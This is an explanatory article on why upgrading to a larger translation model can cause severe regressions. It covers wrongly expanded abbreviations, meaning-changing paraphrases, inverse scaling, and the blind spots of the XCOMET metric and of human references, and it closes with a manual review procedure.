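Sedova and colleagues also took facts from the models' answers and asked the same models to confirm them. No model confirmed all the facts from its own answers. For example, GPT-3.5 answered that Walt Disney was not born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that date as his date of birth. A service therefore can't assume that a model will recognize its own wrong expansion when asked about it, although newer models may be more consistent.

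It is less clear whether this preference for the familiar weakens in larger models. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, report that it doesn't. They gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. In one version, all three wrong options were more famous than the correct answer. They then calculated the correlation between answering correctly and the fame of the chosen option. For the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, it was between −0.82 and −0.89 at every size.

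This is weaker evidence than it appears. When every wrong option is more famous than the correct one, even a model that picked at random would show a negative correlation, so a steady correlation doesn't establish that the bias is steady.

Accuracy is a better guide, and the results are mixed. The table shows results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The last column shows how much lower accuracy is when all the wrong options are more famous than the answer than when they are all less famous.

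| Model | Wrong options less famous | Wrong options more famous | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% | 33.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 58.7% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 55.4% | 9.2 |

The three small models did slightly better when the wrong options were famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest this may be because some famous names have so little to do with the question that they are easy to rule out. But the small models lost 3 to 6 points, compared with randomly chosen wrong options, when one very famous option appeared beside two moderately famous ones. The two commercial models lost about 9 points in the comparison in the table. Abdallah and colleagues conclude from the correlations that the bias is weaker in such models, but judging by accuracy, it might be stronger.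 However, the small models may have lost fewer points because they got most of the questions wrong anyway.

None of these results transfers directly to translation. A multiple-choice question lists the candidates and requires a choice, whereas a translator has to think of the candidates and can leave the letters as they are. Familiarity also may not explain why the larger model chose Western Australia in the headline. Washington State has more than twice as many people, so its name is probably more common in English text. The model may have chosen Western Australia because the letters match the initials of its two words, but one example isn't enough to tell.

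### When it pays to expand

Once a model has a best guess, whether it should write it out depends on how likely the guess is to be right. In the headline, keeping "WA" scored 83.6 and the wrong expansion scored 73.5. The study gives no score for a correct expansion, so assume that it would earn 95. If the guess is right with probability p, the expected score from expanding is

95p + 73.5(1 − p) = 73.5 + 21.5p

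This is higher than 83.6 when p is above 10.1 ÷ 21.5, or about 47%. A system that maximized this score would therefore write out the name even if the expansion were slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The break-even point is sensitive to the assumed score of 95 for a correct expansion. It would be 61% with a score of 90 and 40% with a score of 99.

A developer who picks the model with the highest average score will tend to pick one that expands abbreviations whenever its guesses are better than break-even, even though translation models don't make this calculation themselves. The next table shows the results if the smaller model always keeps the abbreviation, the larger one always expands it, and every case has the same scores as the headline.

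| Expansions that are right | Average gain | Severe losses |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.0 | 53% |
| 60% | +2.8 | 40% |
| 80% | +7.1 | 20% |
| 90% | +9.3 | 10% |
| 95% | +10.3 | 5% |

At 80%, one translation in five is a severe loss, even though the upgrade looks excellent on average. The improvements and the losses both come from writing names out, so training a model to do this less often would remove some of each.

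Readers would usually want the model to be far more certain than the score requires. If a correct expansion is worth B to the reader and a wrong one costs C, expanding is worthwhile only when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

In the XCOMET scores, B is 11.4 and C is 10.1, so a right expansion raises the score about as much as a wrong one lowers it. For a reader, the wrong expansion usually matters more. A reader who sees "WA" in a Chinese sentence can look it up or ask, but has no reason to if the sentence says "Western Australia" instead. If the wrong state does ten times as much harm as the right one does good, the model should expand only when it is at least 91% sure, or 95% if the ratio is 20 to 1.

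### Whether larger models are better with names

A model answering a question can likewise give its best guess or decline to answer. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) compared earlier and later models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The earlier models often avoided questions, while the larger and more heavily trained ones much more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. People who checked the answers frequently missed the errors. This matches the headline, where the smaller model left a visible gap and the larger one filled it with something plausible. But many of the later models had also been trained further to follow instructions and please users, so size may not be the main cause.

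The 2026 multiple-choice study supports that doubt. In one version of its questions, the correct answer was "None of the above". Abdallah and colleagues found that, across the models, this option was chosen only 11% of the time, less than half the rate expected from random guessing, while the most famous name was chosen 34% of the time. On MuSiQue, however, Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the above" 3.2% of the time, Llama-3-8B 23.2% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%. All three are small by current standards, so differences in training probably matter a great deal. Choosing "None of the above" also isn't quite the same as leaving an abbreviation alone, because it asserts that every listed name is wrong.

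There is also good evidence that larger models choose the right meaning more often. In the 2024 study of ambiguous names by Sedova and colleagues, which included questions with and without the hint about the type of thing, Gemma, with 7 billion parameters, gave answers about the right thing 77.6% of the time. Llama-3, with 70 billion, did so 89.9% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 91.9% of the time.

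Those models come from different companies, so a fairer comparison is between Mistral and the larger Mixtral, which share a developer. Without the hint, both were right on 77.6% of questions about the preferred meaning. On questions about the other, less familiar meaning, Mistral was right 63.3% of the time and Mixtral 75.5%, so the larger model was better only where an advantage is most useful. With the hint, Mixtral did worse than Mistral on one name out of the 49, a difference too small to mean much.

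An upgrade can therefore improve a service's handling of names and still cause new severe losses. Llama-3 chose the right meaning 86.8% of the time without a hint. If a larger translator did equally well on 100 headlines like the one about "WA", and the smaller model copied the abbreviation in all of them, the average score would rise by 8.6 points. But about 13 headlines would name the wrong place, where none did before the upgrade.

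## Paraphrases that change the meaning

The second severe loss that Luo and colleagues describe comes from a short Chinese sentence, 我喜欢说什么就说什么. The smaller model translated it as "I like to say whatever I want to say", which is clumsy but close to the source. The larger model translated it as "I like to speak my mind", which reads better but scored 36.33 points lower.

Word by word, the Chinese is 我 (I) 喜欢 (like) 说 (say) 什么 (what) 就 (then) 说 (say) 什么 (what). Repeating "what" on both sides of "then" means "whatever". A reader can divide the sentence in two ways. If "like" applies to everything after it, the speaker enjoys saying whatever comes to mind. If "like" applies only to the first half, the speaker says whatever they like. Both readings are natural, and the second is close to a stock Chinese expression with "want" in place of "like".

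The human reference, "I can say whatever I want", also departs from the Chinese. It adds "can", and it either drops "like" or, on the second reading, turns it into "want". The speaker enjoys saying anything at all in the smaller model's version, is free to say anything in the reference, and enjoys giving frank opinions in the larger model's version.

The larger model arguably changed the meaning. To speak one's mind is to state one's real opinions, while saying whatever one wants can also include jokes, gossip, flattery and lies. The tone may differ too. The Chinese could be a retort to someone who has urged caution, whereas "I like to speak my mind" would suit a job interview.

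On the other hand, people who claim to say whatever they like are usually defending their bluntness, which "speak my mind" describes well. The paraphrase also keeps "like", which the reference doesn't. Luo and colleagues accept that scoring against a reference can penalize a harmless paraphrase, but they argue that this one also changed the intended meaning. We can't be sure what the speaker intended without the surrounding text.

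The change in meaning seems real but small. Both readings of the Chinese contain "whatever", as does the reference, but the larger model's version has no equivalent. Few viewers would notice the omission in the subtitles of a family quarrel, but in a witness statement it would present someone who admitted to saying whatever they liked as someone who speaks honestly.

### How the same ability helps and harms

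Free wording can also improve a translation. Another source sentence in the study is about how hard it is to reach wealth and power "without stepping on others along the way". The smaller model wrote 踩到别人的脚, which means physically treading on people's feet. The larger model wrote 踩着别人往上爬, "climbing up by treading on others", a common Chinese expression for getting ahead at other people's expense. Its score was 25.42 points higher. The human translator went further, dropping the image and writing about hurting and using people.

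The smaller model stayed close to the English wording but changed the logic of the sentence. It wrote that anyone who wants wealth and power "must" tread on feet. In the English sentence, this is only hard to avoid, and the larger model kept "hard".

In both cases the larger model replaced the source's words with a familiar phrase that has a similar meaning. The Chinese expression for climbing over people matches the English idiom almost exactly, but "speak my mind" only partly overlaps with the Chinese sentence. A model that never made such replacements would have avoided the change of meaning in "speak my mind", but it would also have missed the better translation of the climbing expression.

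One can picture the model working out the gist of the source, finding a common phrase with that gist, and writing that phrase, which leaves out any detail the phrase doesn't express. Nobody has shown that the model computes its output this way, but the picture suggests that the details at risk are those that can differ between two sentences with the same gist. The examples below are invented, and both versions are in English for easy comparison.

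| What is lost | Source | Familiar rewording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most of the staff support the plan. | The staff are behind the plan. | The opponents disappear |
| Strength | The tablets may ease the pain. | The tablets do the trick. | Possible relief becomes a sure cure |
| Who acts | The board forced the manager to resign. | The manager stepped down. | The resignation looks voluntary |
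| Negation | On this ward, no news is not good news. | On this ward, no news is good news. | A warning becomes a reassurance |

"Speak my mind" loses the scope of the original. All four rewordings are good English and, like "Western Australia" in the jail headline, show no sign of an error.

### How freely larger models translate

If larger models paraphrase more, an upgrade should bring more of these gains and losses. The early evidence comes from comparisons of GPT models with dedicated translation systems, which learn from pairs of translated texts. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "He survived by the skin of his teeth". A dedicated system kept the skin and teeth in its French translation, while GPT-3 wrote "de justesse", meaning "narrowly".

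*How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy et al., 2023) found that the GPT model text-davinci-003 came very close to the best systems from a 2022 competition in four translation directions. Raunak and colleagues then counted the source words that had no counterpart in each translation. GPT left more words unmatched than those systems did in all four directions, including about 5 percentage points more from Chinese to English.

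Human judgments were less clear for Chinese to English, the direction of the "speak my mind" example. Bilingual raters compared 100 pairs of translations in each of six directions and chose the more literal of the two. Overall, they chose Microsoft's dedicated system 277 times and GPT 193 times. From Chinese to English, they chose Microsoft's system 42 times and GPT 38 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

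Raunak and colleagues also built English sentences around idioms, names or plain descriptions such as "large cake on plate", and had an earlier GPT model and Microsoft's system translate them into German. GPT left more words unmatched in all three groups. Its quality score was 5.90 points higher than Microsoft's on the idioms, but 2.45 points lower on the plain descriptions and 1.50 lower on the names. These scores are consistent with free wording helping figurative language and harming literal sentences. They don't prove it, because the GPT model may have been weaker in German for other reasons, and the automatic score may mark down free wording.

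None of this isolates the effect of size, since GPT differs from a dedicated system in much more than its number of parameters. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* is more useful here because it includes larger and smaller models from the same families. The hypothesis, from translation studies, is that translations become less literal as people draft and revise them. The study measured how closely a translation follows its source in six ways, combined the measures into an index from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal), and averaged the index over translations from English into 54 languages. The table shows results for NLLB, a dedicated translation system, and for two families of language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

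| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 0.6 and 3.3 | 0.619 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 | 8 and 32 | 0.623 | 0.614 |
| Gemma 4 | about 4 and 31 | 0.613 | 0.595 |

The larger model was freer than the smaller one in every family, and the human translators were freer still, at 0.582. In the Gemma 4 family, the larger model's score was more than halfway from the smaller model's to the humans'.

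The index doesn't measure how often that freedom changed the meaning. The study excluded translations with high error scores, because a badly wrong translation also looks free. That made sense for measuring style, but it probably removed many of the translations that changed the meaning. All the sources were in English, so the results don't cover translation into English.

The study then asked each model for up to five successive versions of a translation, each meant to be better than the last. Every model's wording became freer, and the larger Gemma 4 model's ended up much freer than the human translators'. That model's average error score worsened from 3.5 to 4.1 on a scale where 25 is worst, while Qwen3-8B's improved from 7.7 to 4.7. Neither change is strong evidence, because the models produced a fifth version for only some of the texts.

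### Evidence that models are still too literal

Many translations may still be too literal. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three expert translators to mark passages that were unnatural because they followed the source too closely. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three smaller models had translated the documents, sometimes with instructions to write more naturally. On average, 45.0% of the English-to-Chinese documents and 51.1% of the German-to-English ones counted as seriously affected, meaning that such passages made up more than a fifth of the document.

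Li and colleagues trace the problem partly to the translation examples used to train models. In a sample from one training set, 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-to-English ones had the same fault. Asking for natural wording didn't reliably help, but when GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share of seriously affected documents fell from 43% to 25%. This shows that the model could write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

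This finding is compatible with larger models wording sentences more freely, because a model can be too literal in most sentences and too free in a few. If a larger model words every sentence more loosely, it will improve many of the stiff ones and damage some that were already right.

The effect of size may also depend on the language. Li and colleagues found that larger models wrote more natural Chinese than smaller ones, but that all the models did about equally well when translating German into English. The evidence that larger models translate more freely is therefore strongest for translation out of English, whereas "speak my mind" was a translation into English.

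A direct count of paraphrases that change the meaning would be better than an index of freedom. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing one. The study used a language model to rewrite texts until they caused translation errors. Gemini 2.5 and professional translators translated both ordinary and difficult English texts into Czech and German. Annotators then sorted the errors into categories, including "creative reinterpretation", a type of accuracy error.

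On the ordinary texts, creative reinterpretation made up 3.8% of Gemini's errors and 8.3% of the professionals'. On three sets of difficult texts, it made up 8.2% to 15.1% of Gemini's errors and 9.7% to 12.4% of the professionals'. Gemini had the higher share on only one of the four sets. People translate more freely than models, and evidently they also get marked down for it.

These are shares of all errors, so they don't show how many sentences were affected. Annotators also marked outright mistranslations in Gemini's output roughly three to five times as often, and some of those may have begun as free paraphrases. The study didn't include a smaller model from the same family, so it can't show whether an upgrade makes such errors more common.

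### When models replace unusual text with familiar text

"I like to speak my mind" is also a more common sentence than "I like to say whatever I want to say". A public contest in 2022 produced evidence that larger models can favor common wording even when their instructions rule it out. It offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 entries. Four of the winning tasks resemble the losses in translation.

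| Task | What the model had to do | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios" | "priors" |
| Memo Trap | End a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | "fonder" |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after the prompt has redefined π as 462 | 3 |
| NeQA | Choose what a beagle is not, a dog or a pigeon | A dog |

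The researchers gave each model two options and compared the probabilities it assigned to them, rather than letting it write its answers freely. Small models usually repeated the misspelling, and larger ones corrected it more often. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On NeQA, small models mostly guessed, while many larger ones did worse than guessing because they missed the "not".

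McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the text in front of them. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the contest's announcement, offers a similar explanation for Resisting Correction, that larger models have seen more examples of correctly spelled words in their usual contexts. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse in two model families.

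The contestants were looking for tasks on which larger models do worse, so their success is evidence that such tasks exist but little evidence of how common they are. Accuracy also didn't always keep falling as models grew. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, accuracy fell with size at first and then rose, while on Redefine it kept falling. Even where accuracy recovered, the largest model was often no better than the smallest, as on Resisting Correction.

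Wei and colleagues propose, as a speculation, that medium-sized models have learned the easy but wrong task, such as completing a famous quote, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one. Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this:

P(output | source) ∝ P(source | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output accounts for the source, and the second measures how likely that output is as a piece of text. A familiar phrase scores higher on the second factor, so wording closer to the source can win only if it has a bigger advantage on the first. Language models don't calculate the two factors separately, but invented numbers can illustrate how accuracy could fall and then recover.

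| Model | Advantage of close wording in matching the source | Advantage of the familiar phrase as text | More likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Close wording, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Medium | 5 to 1 | 20 to 1 | Familiar phrase, by 4 to 1 |
| Large | 100 to 1 | 20 to 1 | Close wording, by 5 to 1 |

The medium model has learned the phrase well but uses the source no more accurately than the small one does. Replacing the small model with the medium one therefore causes a regression, which moving to the large model repairs. Nobody knows where the two models in the translation study would fall on such a curve, and their positions could differ from sentence to sentence.

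Newer models do better on some of these tasks when they reason longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave the contest tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and varied how long they reasoned. All three got better at Resisting Correction with more reasoning. On Memo Trap, the OpenAI models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The experiment didn't vary model size, so it can't show whether the original trend has disappeared.

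Other recent tests show that familiar text can still mislead strong models. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models solved well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on altered versions, where they often gave a memorized solution that no longer fit. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that nine models did better on real riddles than on questions that looked like riddles but had literal answers. The models may have memorized the answers to the real riddles, which would explain part of the gap.

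Transcribing old documents is a closer parallel to translation, because the text already exists and the model only has to preserve it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) added language models to correct the output of text-recognition software. Each combination of software and model made more character errors overall than the software alone. The study suggests that the models may have modernized old spellings and changed unusual phrases that were already correct.

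*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found similar changes in transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents. Models that read images and write text silently corrected some of the original spelling mistakes and left others alone, so an editor couldn't rely on either behavior. DocTR, a dedicated text-recognition system, didn't appear to correct spelling, but it sometimes misread words.

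## How the damage is scored, and where the score misleads

The larger model lost 10.10 points for naming the wrong state and 36.33 for turning "say whatever I want" into "speak my mind". Most readers would probably consider the wrong state the worse error, because it leaves them with the false belief that jails in Western Australia lack oversight, while "I like to speak my mind" gives at worst a slightly wrong impression of the speaker.

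A gain depends on both models' outputs, so the smaller model could be responsible for part of the difference. Its headline scored 83.60, compared with 93.52 for its version of the Chinese sentence. But even without that comparison, the larger model's paraphrase scored lower, at 57.19, than its headline with the wrong state, at 73.50. An error that is small for a reader can therefore lose more points than a serious one.

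### How XCOMET arrives at a score

XCOMET-XXL, the version used in the translation study, has 10.7 billion parameters. Guerreiro and colleagues trained it to rate a translation as a whole and also to label each word, or piece of a word, as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It processes each translation three times, first alongside the source, then alongside the reference, then alongside both. Each pass produces a rating and a set of labels. The program averages the labels, joins neighboring faulty words into single errors, and calculates a fourth rating from them:

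error rating = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ 25

If the result is negative, the rating is 0. The final score is a weighted sum of the four ratings, with weights on a scale of 100.

| Rating | Most it can contribute, in points |
|---|---|
| Translation with source | 11.1 |
| Translation with reference | 33.3 |
| Translation with both | 33.3 |
| Marked errors | 22.2 |

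One additional major error lowers the error rating by a fifth, which takes 4.4 points off the final score. This is just under the 5-point threshold for a severe loss, so the other ratings must also fall for the loss to count as severe. An additional critical error takes 8.9 points off.

The loss of 36.33 points for "speak my mind" is too large for the marked errors to explain. If XCOMET marked the phrase as one critical error and marked no errors in the smaller model's version, that would account for 8.9 points. Even if the rating based on the source alone fell from perfect to zero, at least 16 points would have to come from the two ratings that use the reference. The reference was "I can say whatever I want". The smaller model's version contains "say whatever I want", while the larger model's version shares only "I" with the reference. XCOMET doesn't count matching words, but it may still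 have scored the smaller model's version higher because it was closer to the reference.

Guerreiro and colleagues themselves suspect that XCOMET relies too much on the reference. They measured its AUROC for detecting hallucinations, which are translations with content unrelated to the source. AUROC here is the chance that a random hallucination scores lower than a random other translation, and guessing gives 0.5. XCOMET-XXL reached 0.890 with a reference and 0.902 without one. The difference is small, but a reference should have raised the AUROC.

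### How people grade errors

The penalties of 1, 5 and 10 come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by the error's effect on the text's usability. The instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describe a minor error as wording that could be better or more natural, and a major one as "Seriously changed meaning, difficult to read, decreases usability".

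Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted the scheme for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on the context, and they expected annotators to disagree about it. They kept major errors at 5 points and minor ones at 1, but counted minor punctuation errors as only 0.1. A missing comma that changes the meaning, such as the one in "Let's eat, grandma", still counts as a major error worth 5 points, because the penalty depends on how the error affects the meaning, however little text is involved.

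The error weights don't measure harm. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also used stability to compare four sets of weights, and the standard set of 1 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical errors came out best. A critical error therefore counts ten times as much as a minor one, though it could easily do a hundred times as much harm.

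Under MQM, "Western Australia" would be a major error if "WA" means Washington, or a critical one in a scheme that has that level. Most annotators would mark "speak my mind" as a minor error, though a strict one would mark it as major. The worst possible result in XCOMET's error formula is 25 penalty points, so a major error deducts 20 points out of 100 and a minor one deducts 4. A human annotator might penalize the wrong state five times as heavily as the paraphrase, or equally if both are major, but XCOMET's penalty for the paraphrase was more than three times its penalty for the wrong state.

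### What happens when the reference is wrong

The scores in the translation study also depend on whether the human reference is correct. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested how metric scores change when it is wrong. They took 705 English passages with human-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean from WMT24++, one of the collections used in the translation study. They damaged these reference translations in seven ways and scored the same machine translations against the clean and damaged versions. When native speakers compared a sample of the references, they preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

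Three of the eight metrics never use a reference, so the damage can't affect them. The table shows results for two of the other five, XCOMET-XXL and chrF, averaged over the three languages. The older metric, chrF, counts the short strings of characters an output shares with the reference. A metric fails on a passage if the translation scores higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one.

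| Damage to the reference | chrF fails | XCOMET-XXL fails | Average fall in XCOMET-XXL, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or missing letters | 0% | 2% | 32.6 |
| Fragments left in English | 1% | 1% | 36.8 |
| Translation into the wrong language | 0% | 12% | 17.6 |
| Replaced by a neighboring sentence | 0% | 4% | 46.3 |
| Neighboring sentence added | 0% | 3% | 12.3 |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 7.3 |
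| Names swapped for other names | 98% | 27% | 6.0 |

The changes in the last two rows, which leave a sentence fluent but make its meaning false, lowered the XCOMET score least. Scrambled letters lowered it more than five times as much as swapped names did. One likely reason is that the scrambling affected between 30% and 90% of the reference, while a swapped name is often only a word or two. If XCOMET is sensitive to how much of the text differs, that would also help explain the two translation examples, since "speak my mind" replaced most of a short sentence and "Western Australia" was one phrase in a longer headline. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because an entire extra sentence lowered the score by only 12.3 points.

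Swapping names lowered the XCOMET score by an average of 0.06 on its scale of 0 to 1, or 6 points on the scale Luo and colleagues use, barely over their threshold for a severe loss. For English to Chinese, the direction of the "WA" headline, the average fall was 4.1 points, under the threshold. On the third of passages with the fewest names, the average fall was 1.5 points and XCOMET failed 38% of the time. Real reference errors look most like this group. In the competition data that Kim and colleagues examined, 87% of the references with a name error had exactly one.

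These figures don't measure how much a wrong name in an output lowers the score, because Kim and colleagues changed the references, not the outputs. The source still supported the name in the translation. A wrong name in the reference could therefore have little effect on a metric that makes good use of the source, and a small fall in score may partly reflect this strength.

The chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points when the names changed, which is also hard to believe as an effect of names alone. Replacing a correct name with a random one should usually reduce the overlap with a translation, and it changes too few characters to move the score that far in either direction. In the German example that Kim and colleagues print, the clean and damaged references differ in most of their wording. If many of the damaged references were reworded in ways that happened to match the machine translations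 better, XCOMET's scores would have risen too, and its 27% failure rate would exaggerate how often it misses a changed name.

Kim and colleagues argue that a language model has the information needed to catch a swapped name. They gave Qwen3.5-27B the same references as guidance while it translated. The other six kinds of damage moved its translations 23 to 25 points away from the clean reference on an edit-distance measure, while swapped names moved them only 1.4. They conclude that the model largely ignored the wrong names. But one wrong name changes very few words in a long passage, so the distance would be small even if the model had copied it.

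Comparing XCOMET with a similar metric that doesn't use references didn't help either. The size of their disagreement identified swapped names with an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to guessing. The swaps also changed how whole systems ranked. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, two or three of the 36 pairs changed order with XCOMET, depending on the language, and six to eight did with chrF.

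Human references often contain errors. In the annual WMT translation competitions from 2022 to 2024, annotators graded the references the same way as the machine translations. Kim and colleagues found that the annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. The top figure is for Chinese to English in 2023, where the reference ranked 12th out of 16. In 2024, the best machine translation beat the reference in all three language pairs. Some of the range reflects how strict the annotators were, and many of the errors were minor. But a correct translation can lose points for differing from a faulty reference, and this will happen more often as models become better translators than the people who wrote the references.

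### How well XCOMET notices errors in outputs

Guerreiro and colleagues ran a more direct test when they introduced XCOMET. They took English translations from Chinese and Hebrew in which the metric had marked no errors, and swapped the names. In the Chinese set, the score typically fell by around 20 points, so a wrong name in an otherwise perfect translation usually causes a severe loss. XCOMET-XXL still marked no errors in about 7% of the altered translations for each source language.

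Naturally occurring errors seem harder to find than planted ones. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. XCOMET-XXL found 33.5% of the serious errors the linguists marked, while another expert found 65.3%. It also raised more false alarms, as only 36.8% of the errors it marked as serious matched a serious error marked by an expert, compared with 65.3% for the other expert.

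Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues also found weak agreement in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026). They compared the errors marked by XCOMET, run without references, with those marked by professional translators on 225 test items in nine languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, XCOMET scored 0.28 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.55. A serious error can involve very little text. In one of their examples, a Danish translation turned a shorter stopping distance into a shorter stopping time, which changed the question. When XCOMET misses an error, its total score can still be low, because marked errors account for only 22.2 of the 100 points.

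### Sound paraphrases counted, wrong names left out

A count of severe losses can therefore wrongly include paraphrases that are far from the reference but keep the meaning, and it can miss incorrect names that lower the score only slightly.

A wrong name is easier to overlook after an upgrade because the larger model often improves the rest of the sentence. Suppose these improvements add 5.8 points, about the average gain in the translation study. The table shows the net change in score for four possible penalties for the wrong name. The first two are the average drops in the reference experiment, for Chinese and for all three languages. The third is roughly the loss on the headline, and the fourth is the typical drop when Guerreiro and colleagues swapped names in outputs.

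| Penalty for the wrong name | Gain on the sentence | Group in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | +1.7 | Substantial gain |
| 6.0 | −0.2 | Tie |
| 10.1 | −4.3 | Minor loss |
| 20.0 | −14.2 | Severe loss |

In the first row, the study would count a translation that names the wrong place as a clear improvement.

Nobody has measured how often the metric counts a sound paraphrase as a severe loss or misses a wrong name, so the 7.10% rate of severe losses could be too high or too low. The two errors can also cancel out in the total. If the metric flags 71 severe losses in 1,000 requests, but 20 of those are sound paraphrases and another 20 wrong names go uncounted, the true number of serious regressions is still 71. Anyone who inspected only the flagged cases would review 20 harmless ones and miss 20 serious ones. They would also overestimate the problem of free paraphrasing and underestimate the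 problem of wrong names.

The translation study can't reveal these mistakes because Luo and colleagues trained their router to predict gains in XCOMET-XXL score, then judged it by the average gain in the same score. If XCOMET hardly penalizes a certain kind of wrong name, training will do little to steer the router away from requests that lead to it, and sending those requests to the larger model will hardly lower the router's results. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match human judgment and that the router can inherit the metric's biases. Scoring the results with another metric would help only if that metric had different weaknesses. MetricX-24-XXL, a strong competing metric from Google, failed on 23% of swapped names in the reference experiment, almost as many as XCOMET.

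### What distance from a reference can flag

A reference-based score can still help decide which outputs to check. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) used distance from references this way to audit translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Four models (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each translated 1,700 passages into English. Each passage already had three respected human translations, which often differ from one another.

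Another model converted every translation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Metzger and colleagues found the center of the three human translations and calculated

drift = distance from the machine translation to the center ÷ average distance from the human translations to the center

A drift of 1 means the machine translation is about as far from the center as the human ones. Of the 6,800 machine translations, 1,203 had a drift above 1.5. Three language models then judged each of these against the Pali and all three references, and the majority decided. The judges had to call an error major if a reader relying only on the translation would be materially misled.

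| Drift | Translations | Valid | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| Above 3 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% |

Distance from the references is a sign of trouble, but it is a poor way to judge any one translation. In one passage, the daughters of Mara, a tempter in Buddhist stories, promise to tie up the Buddha and put him in their father's power. A machine translation with a drift of 2.48 had them threatening to tie up their father instead. In another passage, a monk explains why he begs for alms without first enjoying life's pleasures. The machine translation was compressed but correct, and its drift was 4.67. The harmless translation was much farther from the references than the one that reversed the story, just as "speak my mind" lost more points than "Western Australia".

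Of these two translations, COMET, an older metric related to XCOMET, correctly scored the valid one higher (0.670) than the wrong one (0.611). Among the flagged translations, COMET scores were also somewhat more closely related to major errors than drift was. A learned metric may therefore be better than plain distance for choosing cases to review, even though it is unreliable on individual cases.

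The judges could label an error as an overly free paraphrase, but they gave that label to none of the 169 major errors. The most common labels were omission (52) and wrong religious term (35). Each error had only one label, so a loose paraphrase that changed who did what would probably have received a different one. Still, the result suggests that free wording rarely misleads readers unless it also changes something specific.

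Some translations with serious errors were close to the references. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 translations with a drift below 1.5 and found major errors in three. If that rate held for all 5,597 translations below the threshold, about 84 would have major errors, a third of the estimated total. This estimate is based on only three cases, so the true number could be from about 30 to 240.

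The risk of major errors at a given drift also depended heavily on the model. Above a drift of 3, 74.4% of Grok 4.3's 82 translations had major errors, while none of GPT-5.5's 20 did. So a service that sets a drift threshold using its old model's errors can't assume that the same threshold will suit a new model.

### Checking a suspected regression by hand

In MQM, as W3C defines it, a problem flagged by a program is only an "issue" until a person examines it. The following procedure applies that principle to a pair of outputs from an upgrade.

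1. Gather the source with its surrounding text, both translations and the reference. Hide which model wrote which translation, and shuffle the order.
2. Read the source before the reference. Note what each name refers to, who does what, and any numbers, negations and limiting words such as "most" or "may". Check the reference against these notes. If it fails, disregard the metric's score.
3. Check each translation against the notes and mark every error. Grade it by what a reader who had only that translation would wrongly believe, using the definition of a major error from the Pali audit.
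4. Have someone review the marks, looking especially for errors that the first person missed.
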